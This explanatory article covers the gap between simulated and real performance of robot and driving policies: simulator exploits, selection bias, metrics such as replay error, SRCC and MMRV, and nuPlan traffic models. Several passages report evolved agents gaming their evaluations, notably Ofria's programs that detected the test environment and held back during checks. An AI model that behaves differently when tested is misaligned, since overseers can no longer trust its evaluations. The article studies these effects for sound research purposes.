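In further simulated tests, Muratore and colleagues changed one physical value at a time. The policies from the single simulator coped less well than the others with changes in the ball's mass, the friction and the delay before a command took effect. Changing the radius of a small gear on the motor made little difference to any policy, so holding that radius constant in training was harmless, at least over the range they tested.

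A learned simulator, also called a world model, can learn the same error as a policy. If it learned only from the dry-road simulator, it would predict that a car stops in 6.4 metres on any road, and a car that used it to plan would brake too late on a wet one. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists sim-to-real transfer among the persistent challenges for such models.

### Cues that work only in training

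A policy has no reason to respond to something the simulator holds constant, even if it matters outside. It can also learn to respond to a cue that matters only in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution couldn't build the answer into the networks. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

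Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed without telling them apart. It could do the opposite of what its last reward suggested, eating after poison and refusing after food. If food and poison are equally common and come in random order, that rule is right only half the time. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

Cues can also reveal that a test is under way. In another of the accounts, Charles Ofria was evolving self-copying programs and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when those inputs appeared.

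Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the rates kept rising. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some fast ones passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

Scripted traffic can provide misleading cues too, because a planner may learn to pull out in front of cars that always give way.

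### Exploiting faulty rules

Faulty rules can also reward behaviour that would be useless or impossible in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting modelling errors and unusual cases that the simulator handles badly.

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used the simple Euler method, which added little false energy to ordinary motion but more to fast motion. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures evolved for jumping exploited a fault in the collision rules, launching themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their bodies together.

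Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have very few cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. Repeating this made the robots vibrate and drift across the ground, using energy that had no physical source. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

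In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to what would be one of the worst possible landings on a real carrier.

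Navigation policies in the simulator Habitat likewise learned to slide along walls that would have stopped a real robot.

Some apparent exploits would work just as well in reality. When Sims scored creatures by their average speed over ground, they became tall and rigid and simply fell over. A real tower falls over too, so the fault was in the score, and better physical rules would not have removed it.

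Repairing one fault may also expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts show that exploitation happens but not how often. The selection also favours spectacular cases. A controller that gains 3 percent from a slightly wrong friction rule looks ordinary, so nobody has reason to investigate it.

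### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score tends to overestimate its real score, even when no policy dramatically exploits the simulator. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 policies that would each score 0.6 in reality, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average simulated score is correct, but the developer keeps only the best policy. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so that policy appears to score about 0.92. The best of 10 policies would appear to score 0.75, and the best of 100 about 0.85.

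If the errors come from the simulator's rules, rerunning the winner in the same simulator will give about 0.92 again. Only a test with different errors, ideally in the real world, will show the drop to 0.6.

Errors are rarely independent, because one wrong friction coefficient affects many policies in similar ways. If the policies share half of their error variance, the winner appears to score about 0.83. An exploit has the opposite effect, since a single policy with an enormous error can outscore every policy that doesn't exploit the simulator.

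Selecting policies in a flawed simulator can still be useful. Suppose the true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.6. The policy that scores highest in the simulator, out of 1,000, now appears to score 0.96 but really scores about 0.67 on average. That is better than a random choice, though the best policy in the group would score about 0.76.

Muratore and colleagues call the overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average return of policy θ over n simulators with randomly drawn physical values, and let J(θ) be its average over all the simulators that could have been drawn. Then:

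bias = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0

E stands for the average over all possible draws of the n simulators. The proof is that in any one draw, the top score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is best overall. That policy's average score over all draws is its true score, so the average top score can't be lower than that.

The bias shrinks as the number of random draws grows. In one toy example, a person in a catapult doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus, and sets the spring to fly as low as possible. Even when the setting is optimised over 30 random draws of the planet, the person flies about 0.9 metres higher than predicted.

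The theorem does not cover real data, because it compares the sampled simulators with the whole range they came from, and the real world may lie outside that range. If a simulator makes every policy look much worse than it is, even the best-scoring policy's score may be too low. The theorem predicts overestimates when the errors have no such overall bias.

Muratore and colleagues detect the bias during training. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then train copies of it further on fresh sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate there, the candidate fits its own simulators too closely, and the procedure starts another round with more simulators. This finds errors that vary between simulators, but it can't find a missing brake delay if every simulator leaves it out.

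Another approach generates many candidates in simulation and chooses among them with real trials. Lehman and colleagues describe how Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. When the real robot was damaged, it tried gaits from the collection and found a working one in under two minutes. The simulated scores guided the search, but the robot abandoned any gait that failed in a real trial. In one simulated gait, the robot walked without its feet touching the ground, which the team had thought impossible. It had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows, which was a legitimate way to walk even though it looked like an exploit.

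### Abstractions designed to transfer

Merging states can also protect a policy from a simulator's errors. For example, wrong colours don't affect a robot that steers only by a laser range finder. Designers therefore often replace camera images with simpler descriptions. Keypoints reduce a mug to the positions of a few points, such as the rim and the handle, while depth images record distances instead of colours. These descriptions still contain sensor errors.

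In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Koltun and colleagues applied this idea to driving. They divided the system into modules so that the learned policy did not handle raw sensor input or the vehicle's low-level dynamics. After training in simulation, the policy drove a one-fifth-scale robotic truck in various conditions on two continents without further training.

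This arrangement helps most where another module can correct the simulator's errors. If a real truck responds to the throttle more slowly than the simulated one, a speed controller can measure the difference and apply more power. But on the wet road in the earlier example, no controller can stop a car travelling at 10 m/s within 7 metres. A policy that chooses when to brake still needs information about the road, or must leave enough room to stop in the worst case.

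Leaving detail out of the simulator itself sometimes helps too. Deng and colleagues cite work by Truong and others in which visual navigation policies transferred better after the researchers replaced simulated forces with a simpler model of motion, particularly when training time was short.

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test. A language model that can also interpret images writes programs that control a robot through 18 operations, such as requesting a camera image or measuring an object's visible shape. In simulation, the system learns a library of written advice and code templates rather than new network weights. The real robot has its own implementation of the same operations.

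The interface withholds information that only a simulator has, including the exact positions of objects and whether the task has succeeded. Simulated depth measurements come from a pair of camera images, although the simulator could supply exact distances. A second language-model agent may use the hidden information to diagnose failures, but it must phrase its advice in terms of what the robot can observe. A third agent accepts a change to the library only if 25 further simulated runs support it. Those runs guard against lucky results, but they can't reveal an error in the simulator's rules because they use the same rules.

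The library has two levels. Local skills cover actions such as grasping an object, and task programs combine them into longer sequences and recover from mistakes. He et al. trained the library on a simulated Franka arm and then used it unchanged on a real UR5e, a different model of arm. Each figure below comes from 20 real trials.

| Real task | No learned skills | Local skills only | Local skills and task programs |
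|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Sort objects | 35% | 80% | 85% |
| Build an equation from cubes | 35% | 65% | 85% |
| Put an object in a drawer and close it | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 27.5% | 56.25% | 78.75% |

The same language model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled the robot through the same interface in all three columns, so the gains are good evidence that the simulated lessons were useful in reality. The gains don't measure the performance gap, because He and colleagues give no simulated scores for these four tasks. The system also had a lot of help from outside the simulator, since the language model could already interpret real images and the real robot supplied its own calibration and low-level control.

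In further simulated tests on long tasks outside its training, the library succeeded 76 percent of the time when the researchers changed the instructions, but only 36.5 percent when they moved the objects. In an earlier round of those tests, it put a bowl in a drawer in 20 percent of trials after the objects had been moved. A rival system called Zetta, built around a neural network that controls the arm directly, succeeded in 75 percent. He and colleagues attribute such differences to the network's tighter reactive control in narrow spaces.

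## How is the gap measured?

Robotics researchers mostly measure the reality gap with replay error, which compares how the simulated and real robots move. To compare the scores that policies get in simulation and in reality, they use a correlation coefficient and a ranking measure. (In driving research, they also rate the realism of simulated road users and compare simulated driving tests with tests on real cars.)

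### Replay error

To calculate replay error, a researcher records a real robot's commands and movements, puts a simulated robot in the same starting position and sends it the same commands. Aljalbout and colleagues give the formula

replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_sim,t − s_real,t ‖²

Here T is the number of time steps, s_sim,t and s_real,t are the simulated and real states at step t, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The calculation needs only a recording, so it is useful when running the robot is expensive or dangerous.

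The average doesn't show when the errors happen. Suppose two simulators replay 100 steps of a robot arm reaching for a can. In the first, the gripper is 1 centimetre out of place at every step. In the second, it is in exactly the right place for 99 steps and 10 centimetres out at the last. Both simulators have a replay error of 1 cm², but the second gripper misses the can, while the first may still grasp it.

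Replay error can make a simulator look worse than it is. The commands are fixed, so a small early error can grow, whereas a policy that watches the object would correct it. Replay error can also make a simulator look better than it is, because a recording covers only the situations the robot was in, and fixed commands don't depend on camera images. A simulator with completely wrong colours can therefore have a replay error of zero.

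Other measures compare simulated images with real ones. Structural similarity, for example, compares their brightness, contrast and structure. It doesn't measure whether the differences affect the policy.

### Correlation and rank violation

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. Their sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

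SRCC = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² × Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation coefficient compares policies' scores in simulation with their scores in reality. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. A value near 0 means the simulated scores are little help in predicting the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues list the coefficient among measures of the reality gap, but it compares only the policies' outcomes.

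The coefficient does not depend on the level of the scores, so adding 0.3 to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves it unchanged. It can also vary a lot by chance when all the policies are about equally good.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which counts a ranking mistake as more serious when the two policies differ more in reality. If R_i is the real score of policy i, and N is the number of policies, then:

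violation(i, j) = | R_i − R_j | if simulation and reality rank i and j differently, and 0 if they agree

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j violation(i, j)

A mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0 means the simulator ranks the policies perfectly. MMRV does not depend on the level of the simulated scores, and it is always low when the policies perform similarly in reality. If every policy succeeds about half the time in reality, a simulator that ranks them at random still gets an MMRV near zero.

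Suppose a developer tests four policies and gets these success rates:

| Policy | Simulation | Reality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correlation is 0.8. The only ranking mistake is between A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. The simulator ranks the wrong policy first and overstates success by 0.3 on average, even though both figures look good. If the job requires a success rate of 0.6, all four policies pass in simulation but only B passes in reality.

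A simulator can rank robot policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulated and real success rates of three policies had a correlation of 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was zero on both. But five of the six simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Predicting how often a robot will fail therefore requires the average error as well.

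### The Habitat experiment

Kadian and colleagues developed their coefficient to test Habitat, a simulator for robots that find their way around buildings. A 2019 competition had taken place entirely in Habitat, and they wanted to know whether its results would hold on a real robot.

"Sim2Real Predictivity: Does Evaluation in Simulation Predict Real-World Performance?" compared how nine navigation policies performed in simulation and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The policies were trained in simulated versions of other buildings, with different sensors and training settings. The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and had cardboard obstacles in three layouts, each of which was scanned with a 3D camera to make a simulated copy. The task was to drive to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. Each policy attempted five routes in each layout three times, both in simulation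 and on the robot, which made 810 runs in all. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones take less than a minute.

Under the competition's settings, all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies were ranked in the wrong order in simulation.

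Much of the disagreement between simulation and reality came from sliding along walls. Some policies had learned to exploit sliding in the simulator, but the real robot's bump sensors prevented it. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a robot that slid around a corner was scored as if it had cut through the wall.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no movement error. It rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five. The competition had not used movement error either, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. The path scores of three of the policies show the effect:

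| What the policy uses | Reality | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Colour camera | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The three policies look equally good with sliding on. When it is switched off, the two policies that trained with sliding lose the most, while the depth-camera policy, which trained without it, loses less. Across all nine policies, the simulated path score was on average 0.10 too high with sliding on and 0.05 too low with it off.

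The improved correlation is probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the real results of these nine policies in this room and didn't test those settings on new policies or in another room. Surprisingly, the best match came with no movement error, even though realistic noise had helped with the Khepera. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their error model, based on other researchers' earlier measurements, may not have reflected real conditions.

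*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) also found that matching the simulator to the real set-up mattered. Scores on a general set of simulated tasks correlated at −0.475 with real scores, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on robots. When the simulated tasks mirrored the real ones, the correlation was 0.895.

### Testing robot policies from SIMPLER onwards

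The Habitat policies learned in simulation, but many newer robot policies learn from recordings of real robots. Developers want to test these newer policies in simulation because comparing them properly can take thousands of real trials. A common type of newer policy is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

SIMPLER, by Li and colleagues, is a set of simulated tests for policies that control robot arms. It places the simulated arm and objects in front of a photograph of the real background and copies the objects' surfaces from photographs. Its scores agreed well with scores from real robots for six policies on three tasks. However, three of the six were snapshots of one policy at different stages of training, including the very beginning, and a barely trained policy is easy to rank below a fully trained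 one.

SIMPLER's background photograph works only for a fixed camera, but many newer robots have a camera on the wrist. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user films a scene for two to five minutes, and software reconstructs it as thousands of small coloured discs, called Gaussian splats, which a computer can draw from any angle. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole scene from one video and uses an AI model to estimate each object's mass and friction. On the SimFoundry tasks, PolaRiS had a correlation more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. But Ranawaka and colleagues ran that comparison without extra training on simulated images, and Jain and colleagues had found that a little of this training improves agreement considerably.

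In *Real-is-Sim*, Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep a simulator running while the real robot works and use camera images to correct the simulation 60 times a second. The policy controls the simulated robot, and the real one copies its movements. For a purely simulated test, they switch off the corrections and disconnect the real robot. They tested four snapshots of a policy that pushes a T-shaped block into place, with 60 real trials for each. The four ranked in the same order in simulation as in the real trials, although the success rates could differ.

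Most of these teams tested their own simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three existing ones, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five recent policies, nine tasks and 1,115 real trials. The team changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects, and calculated the correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulated versions of one robot workstation with the same 200 real trials. The team built both versions.

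| Simulator | Tested on | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 6 policies, 3 tasks | 0.92 | Li and colleagues |
| PolaRiS | 4 policies, 6 scenes | 0.90 | Jain and colleagues |
| SimFoundry | 5 policies, 7 tasks | 0.91 | Ranawaka and colleagues |
| REALM | 5 policies, 9 tasks | 0.79 | Wang and colleagues |
| VLA-Arena | 5 policies, 9 tasks | 0.73 | Wang and colleagues |
| SIMPLER | 5 policies, 9 tasks | 0.40 | Wang and colleagues |
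| Detailed reconstruction | 2 policies, 5 tasks | 0.90 | Verma and colleagues |
| Basic reconstruction | 2 policies, 5 tasks | 0.51 | Verma and colleagues |

SIMPLER has a correlation of 0.92 in one row and 0.40 in another. The policies, tasks and robots all differed, so a good correlation for one group of policies is weak evidence that the simulator will work for another. The correlation also depends on which test conditions change. VLA-Arena's was 0.99 when Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions and 0.24 when they altered the lighting and image quality.

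REALM and VLA-Arena were equally good at picking the best policy, despite REALM's higher correlation. Both ranked the same policy first under all four kinds of change, and that policy was the best in reality under three of them. REALM was better at showing what makes policies fail. In reality, new objects hurt their performance most, followed by new layouts, and only REALM reproduced that order.

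Some newer evaluations use public collections of real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and real results from 752 pick-up tasks in RoboArena, a shared real-world benchmark. The correlations for opening and closing things are less certain because they are based on fewer real trials.

### Few policies and few trials

Five policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.9 from five policies is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.99. With the nine Habitat policies, the range is −0.55 to 0.75 for the original correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the improved 0.844. Rankings of only a few policies are also weak evidence, because a simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six.

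Researchers often get more data points by combining tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates one correlation from 16 method-task pairs. Combining tasks can hide bad rankings, because a simulator that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones will get a high correlation. Suppose two policies score 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy task in simulation, but 0.8 and 0.9 in reality. On a hard task, they score 0.2 and 0.1 in simulation, but 0.1 and 0.2 in reality. The simulated scores rank the policies incorrectly on both tasks, yet the combined correlation is 0.96. *H2RBench* guards against this by also calculating MMRV separately for each task.

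Verma and colleagues' detailed reconstruction had a combined correlation of 0.90 between simulated and real results. However, only two of the five tasks had a clear best policy in reality, and on one of those two, a different policy did best in simulation. The researchers left out mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) because the real ranking was too uncertain.

The real scores are uncertain too. In the example with four policies, suppose that A truly succeeds 50 percent of the time and B 60 percent. If each gets 20 real trials, A will have more successes than B about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten. When A scores higher, an accurate simulator will seem to have ranked the two wrongly. Wang and colleagues ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change. Combining all nine tasks gives at most 45 trials per policy for each kind of change. With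 that many trials, two policies with success rates near 50 percent would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable.

Simulated scores also vary between runs. Verma and colleagues ran one policy on a bottle task in three batches of 20 trials with the same reconstruction, and the average scores were 3.45, 5.95 and 6.50 out of 20. Because of such variation, *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) separates agreement between rankings from statistically clear differences between policies. Its simulated rankings matched the real ones in 8 of 9 comparisons.

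Some comparisons are clear even with small samples. The average error in Verma and colleagues' scores was 7.0 percentage points with the detailed reconstruction and 17.5 with the basic one. The 95 percent interval for the difference, 5.0 to 17.1 points, excludes zero, but the interval for the difference in correlation, −0.08 to 0.87, includes it. Verma and colleagues work for Kaedim, whose software made the detailed reconstruction. Kaedim also paid for the real trials, although an outside company ran and graded them.

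### Finding the source of a gap

When simulated and real scores disagree, replaying identical commands in both helps narrow down the cause. If the simulated arm drifts from the real one while moving through empty air, the problem is probably in the motors, the controller or the delays. If the two diverge only when the gripper touches something, the contact rules are more likely to be wrong. If the replay matches but the policy behaves differently when it controls the arm itself, a difference in the camera images may be the cause.

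Li and colleagues replayed recordings of a robot picking up a Coke can. With stiffness and damping values taken from the real controller, the simulated arm missed the can. With values fitted to real recordings, it picked the can up. They then deliberately used less accurate values to test whether replay error affected policy rankings. Replay error, which they calculated by adding position and rotation errors, rose from 0.131 to 0.267 with one set of values and 0.432 with another. MMRV, a measure of ranking error, rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100, so in this case lower replay error went with more accurate rankings.

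The definition of success also needs checking, because a difference in scoring can be mistaken for a difference in physics. In Real-is-Sim, a real trial succeeds if the block reaches its target, while a simulated trial succeeds if the policy's own estimate of its progress exceeds 0.9. If the estimate exceeds 0.9 when the block hasn't reached its target, the trial would pass in simulation and fail in reality, even if the simulator's physics were perfect. Verma and colleagues used automatic rules to grade simulated trials and people to grade real ones, so they checked 30 simulated trials by eye and agreed with the rules on 28.

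Even with the same definition, equal scores can come from different behaviour. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy succeeded in 100 percent of real trials and 80 percent of simulated ones on a task with a bowl and a spoon. The real robot placed the spoon on the first try, while policies in simulation often needed several attempts at such tasks. The gap would have been much larger on a task where the first mistake counted as a failure.

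Settings can also differ by accident. Verma and colleagues wrote a program that compared nine settings before accepting a simulated run. It rejected six complete runs in which the camera was at the wrong height, an error they could not have detected from the scores.

The easiest way to separate the remaining possibilities is to change one component at a time, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding. Verma and colleagues' two reconstructions differed in shape, size, surface, mass, friction and background, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these mattered.

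A test on a real building had a similar difficulty. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, sent a four-legged Spot robot to find objects on a university floor. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5 percent, compared with 53.9 percent in earlier simulations. They sorted the 36 failures by cause:

- 15 times the robot stopped at the wrong object
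- 14 times it ran out of time
- 5 times it entered an area that was off limits
- 2 times an operator stopped it from walking into glass

The list gives engineers specific problems to work on, but it doesn't explain the 8.4 percentage point gap. The real test used different objects, room types, detection thresholds and mapping software from the simulation, and there is no matching breakdown of the simulated failures. With 66 trials, the true success rate could be from about 34 to 57 percent, so there may be no gap.

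Changing one component at a time can mislead when components interact. Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers. With a real photograph as the background, MMRV was 0.087 (lower is better). Adding a realistic drawer raised it to 0.142. An engineer who stopped there would have concluded that realistic surfaces do harm, but making the robot arm realistic as well lowered MMRV to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that policies cope badly with images in which some parts look real and others don't.

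In Verma and colleagues' study, the real robot scored zero in 13 of 20 trials of one block-stacking task, but no simulated trial scored zero with either reconstruction. Changing the finger friction, camera exposure and controller settings did not remove the difference. The researchers think the most likely cause is that the simulated arm responds to commands differently from the real one. Replaying the real robot's commands in the simulator could test this directly.

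## What happens when simulated traffic follows hand-written rules?

The other drivers in a driving simulator are part of the simulated environment, so the rules that move them can widen the reality gap, as can the rules for tyres and cameras. Much of the research on planners, the parts of driving systems that choose a car's path and speed, relies on a rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). When researchers replace IDM traffic with traffic learned from recordings, planners' scores often shift by several points out of 100. But the same planner's score can rise with one learned replacement and fall with another, and nobody has checked either IDM or learned traffic against a real road.

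### The Intelligent Driver Model

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published IDM in 2000, in a study of traffic jams. The model calculates how hard a car accelerates or brakes behind the car in front:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

- v is the car's speed, and v₀ is the speed it would reach on an empty road.
- s is the gap to the car in front, and s\* is the gap the car tries to keep.
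- s₀ is the minimum gap in standing traffic, and T is the headway, the time the car tries to stay behind the one in front.
- Δv is how fast the car is closing in on the one in front.
- a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.
- δ controls how sharply acceleration fades as the car nears v₀.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and an exponent δ of 4. The car in front has the same speed, so Δv is zero and the desired gap is 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 metres. If the actual gap is 30 metres, the car speeds up gently:

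1 − (10/15)⁴ − (17/30)² = 1 − 0.20 − 0.32 ≈ 0.5 m/s²

Now another car moves over from the next lane at the same speed, 8 metres ahead:

1 − (10/15)⁴ − (17/8)² = 1 − 0.20 − 4.52 ≈ −3.7 m/s²

Under the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the gap s stays at 30 metres until the new car counts as being in the lane, so the car behind goes from gentle acceleration to hard braking in a single time step. A human driver would often notice an indicator or a sideways drift and ease off early. If the new car is also 2 m/s slower and the comfortable deceleration b is 2 m/s², the formula gives braking of 8.3 m/s², which is more than tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can deliver.

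The car reacts late because IDM's formula has no term for traffic in the next lane. Fitting IDM to recordings of real drivers can make its following distances more realistic, but it won't make the car react sooner.

The error can help or hurt a planner under test. No matter how aggressively the planner cuts in, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) car behind will never speed up to close the gap, and it will brake hard once the merge is complete. But an IDM car may also drive into a test car that is still halfway between lanes, where a human would have slowed down.

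### nuPlan and the rule-based planner that won

nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners, is built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds, and the planner chooses the test car's movements ten times a second. It gets an exact map and the exact positions of other road users, so nuPlan doesn't test perception at all. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow IDM.

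*Mosaic* (2026) describes the closed-loop score, which is an average over all scenes and ranges from 0 to 100. Each scene's score is a weighted average that rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping a safe time to collision. Serious failures, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, reduce the scene's score to zero.

Replayed traffic is also flawed because it does not react to the test car. In *AETHER* (2026), a newer test system, between 39 and 47 percent of runs with replayed traffic ended in a collision. In most of these, the planner was not at fault, because a replayed vehicle had hit a test car that had left its recorded path. When the same vehicles could react, such collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs, while the number that planners caused did not change significantly. Replacing the reactive traffic with a few IDM vehicles changed the outcome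 of about half the runs and raised the scores, but this also reduced the number of vehicles, so the differences can't be attributed to IDM alone.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, reported a surprising result on nuPlan. They used IDM itself as a planner, and with IDM traffic it scored 77, compared with 72 for the best planner in their comparison that had learned to drive from recordings. They then built a better rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, which works in four steps:

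1. It uses IDM to generate 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
2. It predicts the other vehicles' movements by assuming that their velocity stays constant.
3. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own.
4. It follows the candidate with the highest score.

PDM-Closed scored 92 with IDM traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. A version with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

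The result was good evidence that the learned planners of 2023 were weak at closed-loop driving, but weaker evidence that hand-written rules are enough for real traffic. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and it chooses its path with something close to the test's own scoring function. Its makers called IDM traffic "unrealistically passive". nuPlan's developers report in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that their metrics reward conservative driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can largely solve Val14, the set of about 1,100 scenes that Dauner and colleagues used.

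Learned planners have since caught up. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning with a simple reward, which scored 90.6 with IDM traffic and 91.3 with replayed traffic. Newer papers, such as *ExecDiffuser* (2026), still compare new planners under both kinds of traffic.

When nuPlan replays a recorded human driver's path on Val14, the human scores 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 with IDM traffic. The driving is identical, but with IDM the other cars no longer move as they did in the recording, and the replayed human can't respond to them. PDM-Closed's 12-point lead over the human with IDM traffic therefore doesn't mean that it drives better than a person.

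### Replacing IDM with learned traffic

In *When Planners Meet Reality* (October 2025), Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with SMART agents. SMART is a neural network that predicts traffic much as a language model predicts text. It selects each vehicle's next half-second of movement from a fixed set, based on the map and the recent movements of all nearby vehicles. It then predicts again from the updated scene, so its vehicles can react to a test car in the next lane.

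Hagedorn and colleagues compared 14 planners, including the replayed human, on Val14 and on Test14-hard, a smaller set of difficult scenes. The table gives the average change in score when SMART replaced IDM. Imitation planners learn to copy recorded drivers, and hybrid planners combine a learned part with rules.

| Type of planner | Number tested | Change on Val14 | Change on Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
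| Imitation | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Nearly every score fell, so IDM traffic was the easier test overall. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners lose the most in simple scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones. The evidence for the claim about rule-based planners is weak, because it comes from two planners that showed opposite patterns. The plain IDM planner lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on Test14-hard, whereas PDM-Closed lost 4 points on Val14 and only 2 on Test14-hard.

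They also write that IDM distorts the ranking of planners, but the distortion was small on these two sets. Across the 13 planners other than the replayed human, scores with IDM and SMART correlate at 0.99 on Val14 and 0.98 on Test14-hard. The planners range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Still, either kind of traffic would have separated good planners from bad ones about equally well. With SMART, CaRL came first on both sets and led PDM-Closed by 8 points on Test14-hard.

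IDM traffic makes some planner scores too high and others too low, which the averages don't show. IDM vehicles leave large gaps and give way early, so planners look safer and faster than they do with SMART traffic. In scenes with several lanes, though, some scores rose when SMART replaced IDM. The plain IDM planner gained 9 points on lane changes and 12 at pick-up and drop-off zones. When IDM controlled both the test car and the traffic, neither took account of the next lane, and some of the resulting failures were false alarms.

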